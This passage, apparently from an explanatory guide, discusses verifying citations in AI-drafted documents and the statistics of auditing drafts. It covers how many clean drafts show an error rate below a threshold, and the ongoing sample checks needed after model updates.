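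The two-stage checker avoids most of these errors. A program with fixed rules compares each reference with the databases and settles the clear cases, and a model checks only the doubtful ones. Kim and colleagues built that program alongside their test, so they treat its score as the upper limit for such a design. Newer models should also raise fewer false alarms than those in the table.

All these checkers test whether a reference exists and has the right details, but not whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. Checking for support takes much longer, and sources that didn't support the text were the other fault in the HHS notice. The peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) wanted help from AI but doubted its judgement, and one idea was to divide the checking between people and programs according to how much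 each citation matters. For example, a person could open the seven sources behind a report's main recommendation and leave the background references to a program.

### How many clean drafts are enough

Skipping the check altogether saves the most time, but an office needs evidence that its drafts are good enough. The way to get it is to check drafts carefully and count the errors. If a share $p$ of drafts contain an error, the chance that $n$ drafts in a row contain none is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, the office needs enough clean drafts to push that chance down to 5%:

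$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

It therefore takes about 300 clean drafts to show that fewer than 1% have an error, about 60 to show that fewer than 5% do, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% do. Lijo's 140 clean briefs show an error rate below about 2.1%, which is under the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile. So he could have skipped the review, but only because he had already counted the clean briefs.

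A good tool can easily fail this test. A tool that makes an error in one draft out of 200, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 299 clean drafts in a row. An office can instead plan to allow one error, but then it needs about 470 drafts.

The rule also assumes that the auditors find every error. If they catch only 70%, 300 drafts with no errors found show that the rate of errors they can catch is below 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.4%. The drafts also have to be independent, so ten summaries of the same contract don't count as ten separate tests.

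An audit takes little extra work where people already check every draft, because they only have to record what they find. A clinic that signs 60 AI-drafted notes a day could audit 300 within a week. A consultancy that writes 20 long reports a year would need 15 years to audit as many, and the result would apply only to the model and the kind of report it had tested. Audits can therefore justify skipping checks on short, repetitive documents, but not on documents large enough to need a team.

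After the clinic stops checking every note, it should keep checking a sample, because an update to the model could suddenly change the error rate. If it checks one note in ten, picked at random, and the rate jumps to 10%, it has a 96% chance of finding an error within five working days. In those five days it will sign 300 notes, about 30 of them with an error.
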